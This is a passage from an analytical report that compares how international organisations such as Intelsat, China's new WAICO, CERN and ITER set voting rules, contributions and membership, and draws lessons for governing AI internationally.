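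The agreements were interim because the United States was in a hurry. New transatlantic cables due by 1966 might have taken the satellites' customers. The Europeans would accept American control more readily if it was temporary, so the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then, which would put the Europeans in a stronger position, so the American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

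### How the votes worked

Intelsat used weighted voting. A country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii or Puerto Rico raised the American share.

That share was 61 per cent, according to the list of quotas annexed to the 1964 agreement between the operators. Forethought gives 60.1 per cent, probably because two digits of 61.0 were swapped. New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The lowest possible American share was therefore 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent, close to the floor of 50.5 per cent that Forethought reports. With an initial share of 60.1 per cent, the floor would have been 49.9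 per cent, and the United States could have lost its majority.

| Share of votes (per cent) | At the start | With new members at their limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

The United States had more than half the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. No group without the United States could reach that total, so it could veto these decisions, but it needed allies to pass them. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. Britain's 8.4 per cent was not enough alone, but Britain and France together had enough.

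The Europeans could therefore block an important decision by staying united, but on some subjects only temporarily. If members had not agreed after 60 days on a decision about the satellites, budget, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan.

New members weakened the Europeans more than the United States, which kept its majority however many countries joined. The Europeans could jointly veto important decisions only until newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the votes. After that, the newcomers, Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply the 12.5 per cent that the United States needed from other members, so it could in principle pass any important decision without a European vote.

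Members made most decisions unanimously, so they seldom had to rely on these voting rules. The rules could still have affected what members agreed to, because countries that know they will lose a vote have good reason to settle beforehand.

### Weaker terms in 1973

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In February 1969 the United States convened the conference it had promised. It could not offer the old terms again, because the interim agreements required the permanent ones to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications, and to give all parties a part in deciding policy.

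The talks took longer than those of 1962–64 because many more countries took part. A preparatory committee met three times in 1969 to reduce the number of competing proposals. Japan and Australia offered a compromise at a second conference in early 1970, and a working group spent the rest of that year turning it into a treaty. Delegates agreed the text in May 1971. Two thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, four years after negotiations began.

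The United States made three concessions. Its share of the votes could no longer exceed 40 per cent, however much it used the system. COMSAT had to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden.

The new voting rules limited US power more than the 40 per cent cap alone did. Every state had one vote in the new Assembly of Parties, although a smaller Board of Governors with weighted votes handled most business. Under the 1971 agreement, important Board decisions normally needed two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 per cent could block them. But a decision also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

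The United States accepted this because the interim agreements obliged it to negotiate and because it could not run a global telephone system without partners in other countries. It also already had what it wanted most, since Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites and reached the developing countries before the Soviet Union had a rival system. The Soviet Union launched Intersputnik in 1971, but it stayed small.

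Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then lost business to domestic and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. Forethought notes that the United States had less reason to protect Intelsat after the Cold War. The strategic motive that leads a state to found an organisation quickly can later disappear.

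The United States had two advantages that the leading AI states may lack. Its government controlled the only rockets available to the partners and had developed much of the satellite technology, whereas companies own the leading AI systems. Its armed forces could also keep separate, classified satellites while sharing the civilian network, but a general-purpose AI model is much harder to separate from its military uses.

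### China proposes an AI organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea. The Russian news agency Interfax (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026. In June, officials in Beijing said that China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

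On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* noted that no country had formally announced beforehand that it would join. WAICO went from proposal to signature in ten days less than a year. The IAEA took almost three years, and Intelsat took more than three from Kennedy's announcement.

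*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. It is not part of the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

The list of functions is more specific. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists three: harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together, and supporting open-source AI. A draft that Kazakhstan published before the signing limited the organisation's work to civilian purposes, according to Mail.ru (2026). Kazakhstan invited public comments until 15 July, the day before the ceremony, so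 the comments can hardly have affected the text.

WAICO's main tasks are therefore setting standards and sharing access. None of these descriptions mentions inspectors or a joint laboratory. WAICO is easier to join because members do not have to open their own AI industries to anyone.

### Why some accounts count 29 members and others 38

Both numbers are correct, but for different dates. Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that signed later that month: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. That makes 37, but China gives the total as 38 and calls them all founding members. Its announcements do not identify the remaining country. So many signatures in two days suggest that countries could become founding members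 only until the end of July.

The table combines Fudan University's notice with the list of original signatories that RIA Novosti (2026), the Russian state news agency, published on the day.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
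| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The signatories do not include the United States, any other G7 country, any member of the European Union, South Korea or Australia. These countries include most of the states with leading AI companies or essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. China is the only signatory that develops models that compete with the best.

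Some of the other absences are more surprising. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not among the 37, although they belong to the BRICS group of emerging economies with China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. Singapore, a centre of AI research in south-east Asia, is also missing, although most of its neighbours signed. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on either list. WAICO's membership is broad but does not represent the developing world as a whole.

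### Ratification and the missing rules

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published the same day. China was the first signatory to ratify, less than four months after signing, as its foreign ministry told reporters on 9 November (reported by Yicai).

Russia followed quickly. Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that the Russian government had accepted the agreement by decree and told its foreign ministry to notify China, whose government is the agreement's depositary.

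It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business news site, gives 26 November 2026 as the date on which both the agreement and the Russian decree take effect. The date probably applies only to the decree, because it is eight days after news of the decree appeared, and Russian decrees often take effect about a week after publication. If the agreement also came into force that day, it must have needed very few ratifications.

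The official summaries also omit the rules that would show how much control China has. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the signing does not include how members vote, who pays or how a country can join later. Neither do the Interfax and RCC summaries, which list aims and functions. China's spokesman said only that more countries were welcome.

If each member had one vote, China would be formally equal to Lesotho and Dominica, as the United States is to every other governor at the IAEA. China could still have a lot of influence if it paid most of the budget and supplied most of the staff. Voting in proportion to contributions would be closer to Intelsat's system and would probably give China a dominant share of the votes from the start.

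China has used weighted votes before. It led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016. China held about 26 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions needed 75 per cent, so it could block them alone. Britain, Germany and France still joined as founding members, although Washington had urged its allies to stay out. So Chinese leadership does not by itself keep Western governments away. But the bank offered them construction contracts and a share in its decisions, and WAICO has not yet offered them anything comparable.

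### China's case and its critics

China presents WAICO as an answer to the exclusion of developing countries. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, calls it a response to the Global South's demand for help in closing the digital divide. *Economic Daily* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argues that developing countries have far too little say in AI governance and that existing efforts are fragmented. China's foreign ministry says the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and training.

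The complaint about exclusion is justified, because a few rich countries wrote most of the early international rules on AI and companies in two countries make nearly all the leading models. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres made a similar point at the Shanghai conference, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. He also called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. His support was valuable to China, but it does not make WAICO a UN body.

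Gabriela Ramos, who supervised UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and was previously chief of staff at the OECD, argues against WAICO in Perfil (2026). She writes that China wants to set AI rules for everybody else, and that a Chinese-led organisation will worsen the existing fragmentation. She adds that the United States is already preparing to press its allies to choose a side. Ramos helped to build some of the institutions that WAICO may compete with, but she criticises those too, noting that the OECD's AI partnership, which has 46 members, requires newcomers to endorse principles they had no part in writing.

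Ramos also says that all WAICO's founding members take part in China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of investment and construction abroad. This is nearly right, but Brazil declined to join in 2024 and agreed to a looser form of cooperation instead. The overlap is weak evidence of Chinese control, because well over a hundred countries have joined the Initiative and most have not signed up to WAICO.

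WAICO's functions are better evidence, because an organisation that supports open-source AI and common technical standards would help Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open models, find users abroad. This need not harm the other members, since open models are cheap and adaptable, and a government with little computing power may prefer them to an American service that it can only rent. But that government may also become dependent on Chinese suppliers, and its influence over the standards will then depend on the voting rules.

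So far China has promised more than the organisation itself has. At the launch Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to an AI-generated summary by Caixin Global (2026). He also offered AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. The training places would come to 27 a year for each of the other founding members, and fewer if other developing countries also received some. Cambodia's prime minister asked for access to advanced models and computing power, which would be a larger commitment.

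These are China's own commitments, so a country might benefit from them without WAICO, just as friendly governments could get American uranium without the IAEA. China will have to route some of this help through the organisation if it wants members to take it seriously. Kazakhstan's president has already proposed that his country host a regional office for Central Asia.

### What concessions can buy

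| | IAEA | Intelsat | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | United States | United States | China |
| Seat | Vienna | Washington | Shanghai |
| Depositary | United States | United States | China |
| Main rival | Soviet Union joined | Soviet Union stayed out | United States has not signed |
| Founder's protection | Reserved Board seat | Majority of votes until 1973 | Seat and depositary; voting rules absent from the official summaries |

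The United States made different concessions in the IAEA and Intelsat because it had different aims for each. It wanted the Soviet Union to join the IAEA and as many countries as possible to be under inspection, so it gave up any special vote and accepted a headquarters in a neutral city, though reserved places on the Board limited the risk. For Intelsat, it wanted speed and control over the choice of satellite, and it could manage without the Soviet Union. It therefore kept a majority of the votes but agreed to a date for renegotiation.

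The Intelsat bargain was good for both the United States and its partners. The United States gave up little by accepting the 12.5 per cent rule, and it kept most of the control for nearly nine years. By the time it had to accept weaker terms, the system was running and the partners had invested in it. The partners had no competing technology of their own, but they received service, technical information and a guaranteed second negotiation. If they had held out for equal terms in 1964, AT&T might have built the network without them.

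A founder gives up little by making such a promise only if it expects its lead to shrink anyway. Forethought points out that the United States might refuse the same bargain over AI if it expected its advantage to grow. Its allies would have reason to hesitate too. They were able to renegotiate over satellites because the United States still needed their ground stations. If advanced AI made the leading state less dependent on its partners, a right to renegotiate would do little for them unless they kept control of something it needed, such as chip factories.

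China, by contrast, is founding WAICO without being the clear technological leader. Ramos cites Stanford University figures for 2025, when private investment in AI was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, and American developers produced 59 notable models to China's 35. The countries that have not joined WAICO can get advanced AI elsewhere, whereas the Europeans in 1964 had no alternative source of satellites.

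China may not need American and European governments to join WAICO if it wants influence in developing countries and users for its models. The present membership serves that purpose, and China can keep whatever control the agreement gives it. To get rules that also bind American and European developers, it will have to offer their governments a reason to join. The IAEA's founders gave the Soviet Union a reason by reopening their draft before the conference. WAICO's founders have already signed their agreement, so they would have to amend it or add a separate one.

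## Membership rules, votes and contributions

China's summaries of the WAICO agreement leave out the rules on votes, payments and later members. Founders usually negotiate these rules together, because a government that pays a large share wants comparable influence. Founders also decide whether to start with few members or many, and whether to admit any state, as the IPCC does, or choose new members, as the FATF does. They can offer a lesser status to states that want some of the benefits without the full cost. CERN and the fusion project ITER are both joint laboratories, but their founders made nearly opposite choices.

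### Few members or many

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treat membership as something that states design to suit the problem they want to solve. They make three predictions:

- States will restrict membership when members have strong reasons to cheat, because a small group can reserve the benefits for those who cooperate.
- They will also restrict it when they are unsure of one another's intentions, because costly entry requirements put off states that do not mean to cooperate.
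- They will admit more states when the main dispute is over who gains most, because a larger group has more possible trade-offs.

Other scholars then tested the theory in eight case studies. The closing article, *Rational Design* (2001), reports that the prediction about cheating failed in all three cases that addressed it. One reason is that excluding a country can defeat an agreement's purpose. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany is useless to the Dutch. Organisations also rarely expel members, so exclusion is a weak threat. The other two predictions had more support, but the evidence for each comes from only two or three cases, and the contributors did not compare the theory with rival explanations.

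An organisation that starts with the states that want the strictest rules, and admits others over time, can adopt stricter rules than one that every state joins at the start. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) make this argument in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution and state 11 the loosest, and the members choose a single limit for all of them by majority vote. The limit preferred by the member in the middle wins. If all eleven states join, that member is state 6. If only the five strictest join, it is state 3, so the limit is much tighter. The other states can join later, when they are willing to accept that limit.

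A tighter limit for members does not guarantee cleaner water. Suppose state 1 would choose to emit one unit of pollution, state 2 two units, and so on up to state 11, and that members emit exactly what the limit allows. With all eleven inside, each emits six units, or 66 in total. With only states 1 to 5 inside, each member emits three units, or 15 together, and the six outsiders emit 51, again 66 in total. The totals match only because the states are evenly spaced, but the founders of a small group should take into account what outsiders do.

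Gilligan's main objection is that size and ambition trade off only when every member has the same limit. In his own model, one state proposes a list of members with a separate target for each, and all of them must accept. A reluctant state can then take an easy target without weakening anybody else's. This helps explain why some agreements started large. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. Together they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's use of the main chemicals.

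A growing membership may still cause problems later. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, argue that the world trade agreement GATT and its successor, the WTO, did less to promote trade between members as they admitted more countries. Both usually decided by consensus, so each new member could hold up a decision. GATT's early members had also already removed many of the easiest trade barriers, which may explain some of the decline.

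Gilligan's solution is of little use to a joint laboratory. Its members share one site, one main set of machines and one budget, so a reluctant member can hold back the rest. A laboratory is therefore better suited to a small group of founders who agree on what to build. Rules on AI safety, by contrast, could differ between countries, at least for a while, and leaving out a reluctant state with a large AI industry would defeat their purpose.

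### Friends first

Davis (2025), in *Who Joins the Club?*, argues that founders mostly choose friendly states as members, whereas these theories assume that they choose members to suit the task. She studied more than 200 multilateral economic organisations and found that a state was significantly more likely to belong if it was allied with the other members or voted like them at the UN. Trade ties also mattered. According to Davis, founders keep entry rules vague so that they can admit allies quickly and demand more from rivals. But vague rules also let organisations admit too many states, and a member that becomes a rival is very hard to remove.

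Stone (2023), reviewing Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs*, accepts that the correlations are strong but questions what causes them. Allies often share values and economic systems as well as security interests, so the alliance itself may not be the cause. For most organisations, the data record when a state joined but not whether it had applied, so it is also unclear whether an absent rival was refused or never applied because it expected refusal. Application dates are available for the WTO, where alliances predicted both which states applied and which were admitted.

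Only Austria and Spain joined CERN's founding members in its first thirty years, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria joined between 1991 and 1999, after the Cold War. Politics clearly mattered, but the dates do not show how much of the delay came from CERN keeping these countries out and how much from their own governments staying away.

Davis's argument explains the IAEA and ITER less well. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to start both while they were rivals, because each wanted something it could not get from its allies alone.

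### CERN's terms

CERN's convention, which Kowarski reprints, has the kind of open-ended entry rule that Davis describes. It gave the parties to the provisional agreement of 1952 "the right to become members". Any state that had contributed money or equipment and taken part in the work had the same right. This included Britain, which had been an observer. The council could admit other states only "by a unanimous decision of Member States". The convention sets no criteria for these later applicants, so any member could block an applicant without giving a reason.

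Waiting to see whether the laboratory succeeded would also cost money. A state that joined after 1954 had to make a special payment towards what the others had already built, which reduced the other members' bills. Read literally, the rule applied even to Italy and Yugoslavia, two founders that ratified a few weeks after the deadline.

Each member state has one vote in the Council, and most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting. Appointing the director and setting the scale of contributions need the approval of two thirds of all members. A member loses its vote when it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, unless two thirds of the members agree that the cause is beyond its control.

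Members can also stay out of supplementary programmes, the projects beyond CERN's basic work, in which case they neither pay for them nor vote on them. *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations* describes such differentiated rules as a way for members to cooperate despite remaining differences. Such rules let CERN's more ambitious members pursue these projects without first persuading everyone else.

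CERN members' contributions are much less equal than their votes. CERN lists Germany's contribution for 2026 as 251.9 million Swiss francs, or 20.4 per cent of the members' total, and Estonia's as 2.1 million, or 0.2 per cent. Koremenos and colleagues predicted that states contributing unequal amounts would have unequal control. Intelsat's weighted votes fit this prediction, but CERN's council does not.

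Contributions do count in CERN's Finance Committee, which advises the council. To recommend approval of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee needed a majority of the states voting, and those in favour had to provide at least 51 per cent of all contributions. Germany, Britain and France together provide 48.5 per cent, so the other 22 members could narrowly outvote them. If Italy joined the three, they could block a recommendation. The council then decides by one vote per state, but it would be awkward to overrule the members that pay most of the contributions.

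### How a cap moves the cost

After an initial period, CERN's convention bases each member's contribution on its "average net national income at factor cost" over the latest three years with available figures. Net national income is roughly what a country's people and companies earn in a year, minus the wear on buildings and machines. No state has to pay more than 25% of the total for the basic programme.

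When the cap lowers the richest member's contribution, the other members must pay the difference. Suppose that five states, A to E, have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of their joint income. The cap reduces A's share from 50 to 25 per cent, so the other four must cover 75 per cent of the cost instead of 50. If they divide this in proportion to income, each pays one and a half times as much as before. That raises B's share to 30 per cent, which is also above the cap. B's share is therefore cut to 25 per cent as well, and C, D and E divide the remaining half of the cost.

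| State | Share of joint income (%) | After capping A (%) | Final share (%) | Final share ÷ income share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 20 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 1.25 |
| C | 15 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 1.67 |
| D | 10 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 1.67 |
| E | 5 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.67 |

The three poorest states pay two thirds more than their share of income, and A pays half of its share. In return, they depend less on A, because the organisation would lose a quarter of its budget instead of half if A stopped paying.

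CERN's convention set a higher cap on each member's contribution, 30 per cent, until the end of 1954 because members would join at different times. With all twelve founders in, Britain and France would each pay 23.84 per cent, which was under the normal cap. But Italy and Yugoslavia had not yet ratified when the permanent council first met in October 1954, and dividing the costs among the other ten states raised the British and French shares to 27.1 per cent each. Without the temporary cap, the smaller members would have had to make up the difference.

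The cap has no effect in 2026, because even Germany's share is below it. If the United States joined, the cap would reduce its share from more than half to 25 per cent, since the American economy is larger than those of all 25 members combined. The existing members would still pay less than they do now, and Germany's share would fall to about 15 per cent. A new AI laboratory that included the United States and a few much smaller economies would be closer to the five-state example. Its smaller members would have to decide whether depending less on the United States was worth paying more.

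### Associates and observers

States can also take part in CERN without becoming full members. Since 2010 membership and associate membership have been open to states anywhere in the world, according to CERN, if they meet certain criteria and the council agrees. The main routes are:

- A member pays in proportion to its income and has a vote. Its citizens can apply for staff jobs, and its companies can compete for contracts.
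- An associate member pays less and gets less in return. It can attend the council, except for closed sessions, but has no vote. The status can be permanent, or a step towards full membership that normally lasts two to five years.
- An observer can attend the council's open sessions but has no vote. CERN usually gave this status to states that had paid for a significant part of its equipment, such as Japan and the United States.
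- Any other state can sign a cooperation agreement, and its research institutes can then join particular experiments and share their costs.

Poorer countries can join more easily if they pay only part of their contribution at first. A CERN budget paper shows that in 2011 Romania, then a candidate for membership, paid 35 per cent of the contribution its income would have required. It became a full member in 2016. Cyprus is now joining in the same way and owes 1.15 million francs for 2026.

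CERN's associates bring in little money. Together with Cyprus they owe 44.3 million francs for 2026, or 3.6 per cent of what the members pay. India owes 18.9 million and Brazil 11 million. Croatia and Lithuania owe exactly one million each, which suggests a minimum fee. Chile signed its agreement in May 2025 and CERN now lists it as an associate, but it does not appear on the 2026 scale, perhaps because its membership took effect too late.

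The main risk of these lesser statuses is that states that could afford full membership will choose them instead. More than 600 institutes and universities use CERN's facilities, many of them in non-member countries, so a government can give its researchers access to good science without paying into the general budget. CERN can allow this because its members reliably cover the basic costs, which SESAME's members could not do. Founders should therefore secure enough full members to cover these costs before they offer cheaper terms.

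### ITER: a few large members and a generous host

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. It is meant to test whether fusion, the process that powers the sun, could supply electricity. The project grew out of a meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

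Members' shares of ITER's construction cost do not depend on their income. The EU, as host, covers five elevenths (45.5 per cent), which is more than CERN's cap would have allowed. Each of the other six members covers one eleventh (9.1 per cent), so India has the same share as the much richer United States.

The EU accepted this share partly because it badly wanted to host the reactor. In December 2003 ministers met near Washington to choose between Cadarache and Rokkasho in northern Japan, but they split evenly, with China and Russia supporting the EU and South Korea and the United States supporting Japan. The dispute lasted until June 2005, when Japan gave way in return for compensation, which was expensive but kept Japan in the project. Japan could nominate ITER's first director-general, and it received about a fifth of the staff posts and a larger share of the manufacturing work than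 of the cost. Europe also agreed to help pay for fusion research facilities in Japan.

The United States had already left ITER once. Engineers finished a full design in 1998, which was estimated to cost about $10 billion to build, but Congress refused to keep funding the project and the country withdrew. The remaining partners, Europe, Japan and Russia, produced a smaller design that would cost roughly half as much. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return, and China joined the talks at about the same time.

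The United States rejoined ITER before the treaty was signed, so it signed in November 2006 as a founding member, on the same terms as partners that had never left. The agreement entered into force in October 2007. Two months later Congress cut ITER's 2008 funding from the $160 million the president had requested to about $11 million. Payments later resumed, but the treaty had not stopped Congress from withholding most of a year's funding.

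About 90 per cent of members' contributions to ITER's construction consist of equipment. A member pays its own companies to build an agreed part and ships it to France. This is easier to defend in a national parliament than a cash payment abroad, because the money and the skills stay at home. If a part costs more than expected, the member responsible generally has to pay the difference.

The arrangement also makes the reactor harder to build. Several members wanted experience with the same technology, so they divided up single components. South Korea and Europe, for example, each make sections of the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. ITER's managers have to fit these parts together, but they do not control the factories that make them or the national budgets that fund them. In 2024 they postponed the reactor's first operation from 2025 to 2034. The reasons included faulty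 parts, the pandemic and the difficulty of building the first reactor of its kind.

ITER's members share the knowledge the project produces. A member that invents something while working on ITER must license it to the others free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. A state that pays an eleventh of the cost can therefore use nearly all the results. Governments could agree to this partly because no company was selling electricity from fusion, whereas AI companies already sell their models.

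| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | 12 European states | The EU and six other large powers |
| Basis of contributions | National income, with a 25 per cent cap | Five elevenths for the host, one eleventh for each other member |
| Form of payment | Money | Mostly equipment |
| Votes | One per state in the council | Unanimity on major matters; otherwise consensus or votes weighted by contribution |
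| Newcomers | Unanimous decision | Unanimous decision |
| Members in 2024 | 24 | 7 |

An AI laboratory could accept chips, electricity or computing time as contributions. This would cause fewer problems than at ITER, because a data centre uses thousands of standard parts instead of one giant machine with unique components. But chips lose value quickly, so a member that delivered them two years late would supply the promised number at much less than the promised value. The founders would therefore need to define contributions by what the equipment can do on the day it arrives.

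## What keeps states out, or makes them leave

CERN's cap and ITER's payments in equipment help governments that want to join but worry about the cost. Other governments stay out for political reasons that no contribution formula can address. For example, they may refuse to recognise another member as a state, or have laws that forbid the cooperation. Most of these barriers have disrupted scientific organisations, and several now affect AI.

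### Disputed statehood

An organisation of states has to decide who counts as a state. Taiwan is the most important case for AI, because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly, in resolution 2758, gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and expelled the representatives of the government in Taiwan. The UN's agencies then did the same. The Beijing government has opposed Taiwanese membership of organisations of states ever since, and few governments will risk a quarrel with China over it.

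Organisations can work with Taiwan without admitting it as a state. The World Trade Organization admits "separate customs territories" as well as states, so Taiwan joined under that description in January 2002, three weeks after China. The IAEA ended Taiwan's representation in 1971, but its inspectors still check Taiwan's nuclear material under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. An AI body tracking advanced chips would need a similar arrangement. Observer status is less secure. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as "Chinese Taipei" from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

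When UNESCO admitted Palestine, American law required the United States to stop funding it. Two acts from the 1990s prohibit US funding for UN bodies that admit the Palestine Liberation Organization, or that grant full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. UNESCO's members admitted Palestine on 31 October 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The American broadcaster PBS reported that the United States stopped paying the same day.

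President Obama asked Congress for power to waive the ban, but Congress did not grant it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017) describes the consequences. The United States owed 22 per cent of UNESCO's regular budget, or about $80 million a year. Because it did not pay, it lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in November 2013, and by October 2017 its debt exceeded $550 million. That month the State Department announced that the country would leave, and gave the debt as one reason.

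In December 2022 Congress finally allowed a waiver. According to The Jerusalem Post, the president had to report that rejoining would counter Chinese influence or serve other national interests, and the waiver would expire on 30 September 2025. UNESCO's members readmitted the United States in June 2023. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023), its chairman, Michael McCaul, complained about the $612 million in arrears.

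The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defends the ban as a deterrent in *Do Not Reward UNESCO for Granting the Palestine Authority Membership*. It argues that other UN agencies discouraged Palestinian applications after seeing what happened to UNESCO. This is plausible for agencies that relied on American money. But in 2018 Palestine joined the UN's industrial development agency, which had no American contribution to lose because the United States had left in 1996.

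The same two laws would apply to an AI body inside the UN system. Avoiding the word "state", as SESAME's statutes do, would not help, because one of the laws names the PLO. Neither law should apply to a body outside the UN system.

### War and sanctions

On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status. Russia had never been a member, so the Council did not have to expel it. Russian institutes worked at CERN under a five-year cooperation agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. The Council gave notice, and when the agreement ended on 30 November 2024, several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access.

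Some physicists from Russian national institutes kept working at CERN by moving to institutes in other countries. CERN also kept its agreement with the joint institute at Dubna, which is in Russia but is an intergovernmental organisation with its own members. Its physicists could therefore stay when those at Russian national institutes could not. Ukrainian scientists objected, with some reason, since Russia is the institute's host and main funder.

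Full members are much harder to remove. Russia is still in ITER, and Iran is still in SESAME although sanctions prevent it from paying. Founders who expect rivals to join therefore need to decide in advance when they can suspend a member and what happens to its equipment and staff.

### Security laws and export controls

A government can also prevent cooperation by restricting its own agencies' spending. In April 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorised it. Congress has renewed this rule, known as the Wolf Amendment, every year since. Later versions let NASA cooperate if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the work will not transfer technology with security implications.

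The law restricts bilateral activities and does not cover multilateral meetings. In 2013 NASA officials barred Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California, but NASA reversed the decision on these grounds after American astronomers threatened a boycott. NASA also used the certification procedure in late 2023 to let researchers it funds apply for Moon samples that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back. An international AI body could benefit from the same distinction between bilateral and multilateral meetings, since American agencies may be able to meet Chinese officials there even when a law bars them from meeting bilaterally.

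China's space programme continued despite the Wolf Amendment. China never joined the International Space Station and finished building its own station in 2022. Cooperation with NASA might have sped up its progress, but exclusion gave China a reason to develop everything itself.

Export controls can unintentionally disrupt an organisation. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, American engineers no longer knew whether they could discuss technical details with Huawei's staff in standards committees. In June 2020 the department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei for setting standards, and widened this exemption in 2022. Founders of an AI standards body could ask for a similar exemption before the first meeting.

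### Legislatures that will not ratify

In March 1948, 53 states signed the final act of the conference that designed an International Trade Organization. President Truman submitted its charter to Congress, which never voted on it, and in December 1950 his administration stopped seeking approval. Other governments had been waiting for the United States, so the organisation was never founded.

The International Trade Organization already had a replacement in GATT, a trade agreement that 23 countries had negotiated in 1947. Their governments could apply it provisionally under powers they already had. GATT was supposed to last until the new organisation took over, but it remained the main framework for world trade until 1995.

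The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force, because it needs ratification by all 44 states named in it. The US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests. Eight other named states have either not ratified it or, like Russia in 2023, withdrawn their ratification. The treaty's preparatory commission in Vienna still runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which have detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, but a monitoring system can work without the full treaty if members pay for it.

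An American president can enter an executive agreement without the Senate's consent, as happened with Intelsat, but a later president can usually leave it just as easily.

### Sovereignty and the American withdrawals

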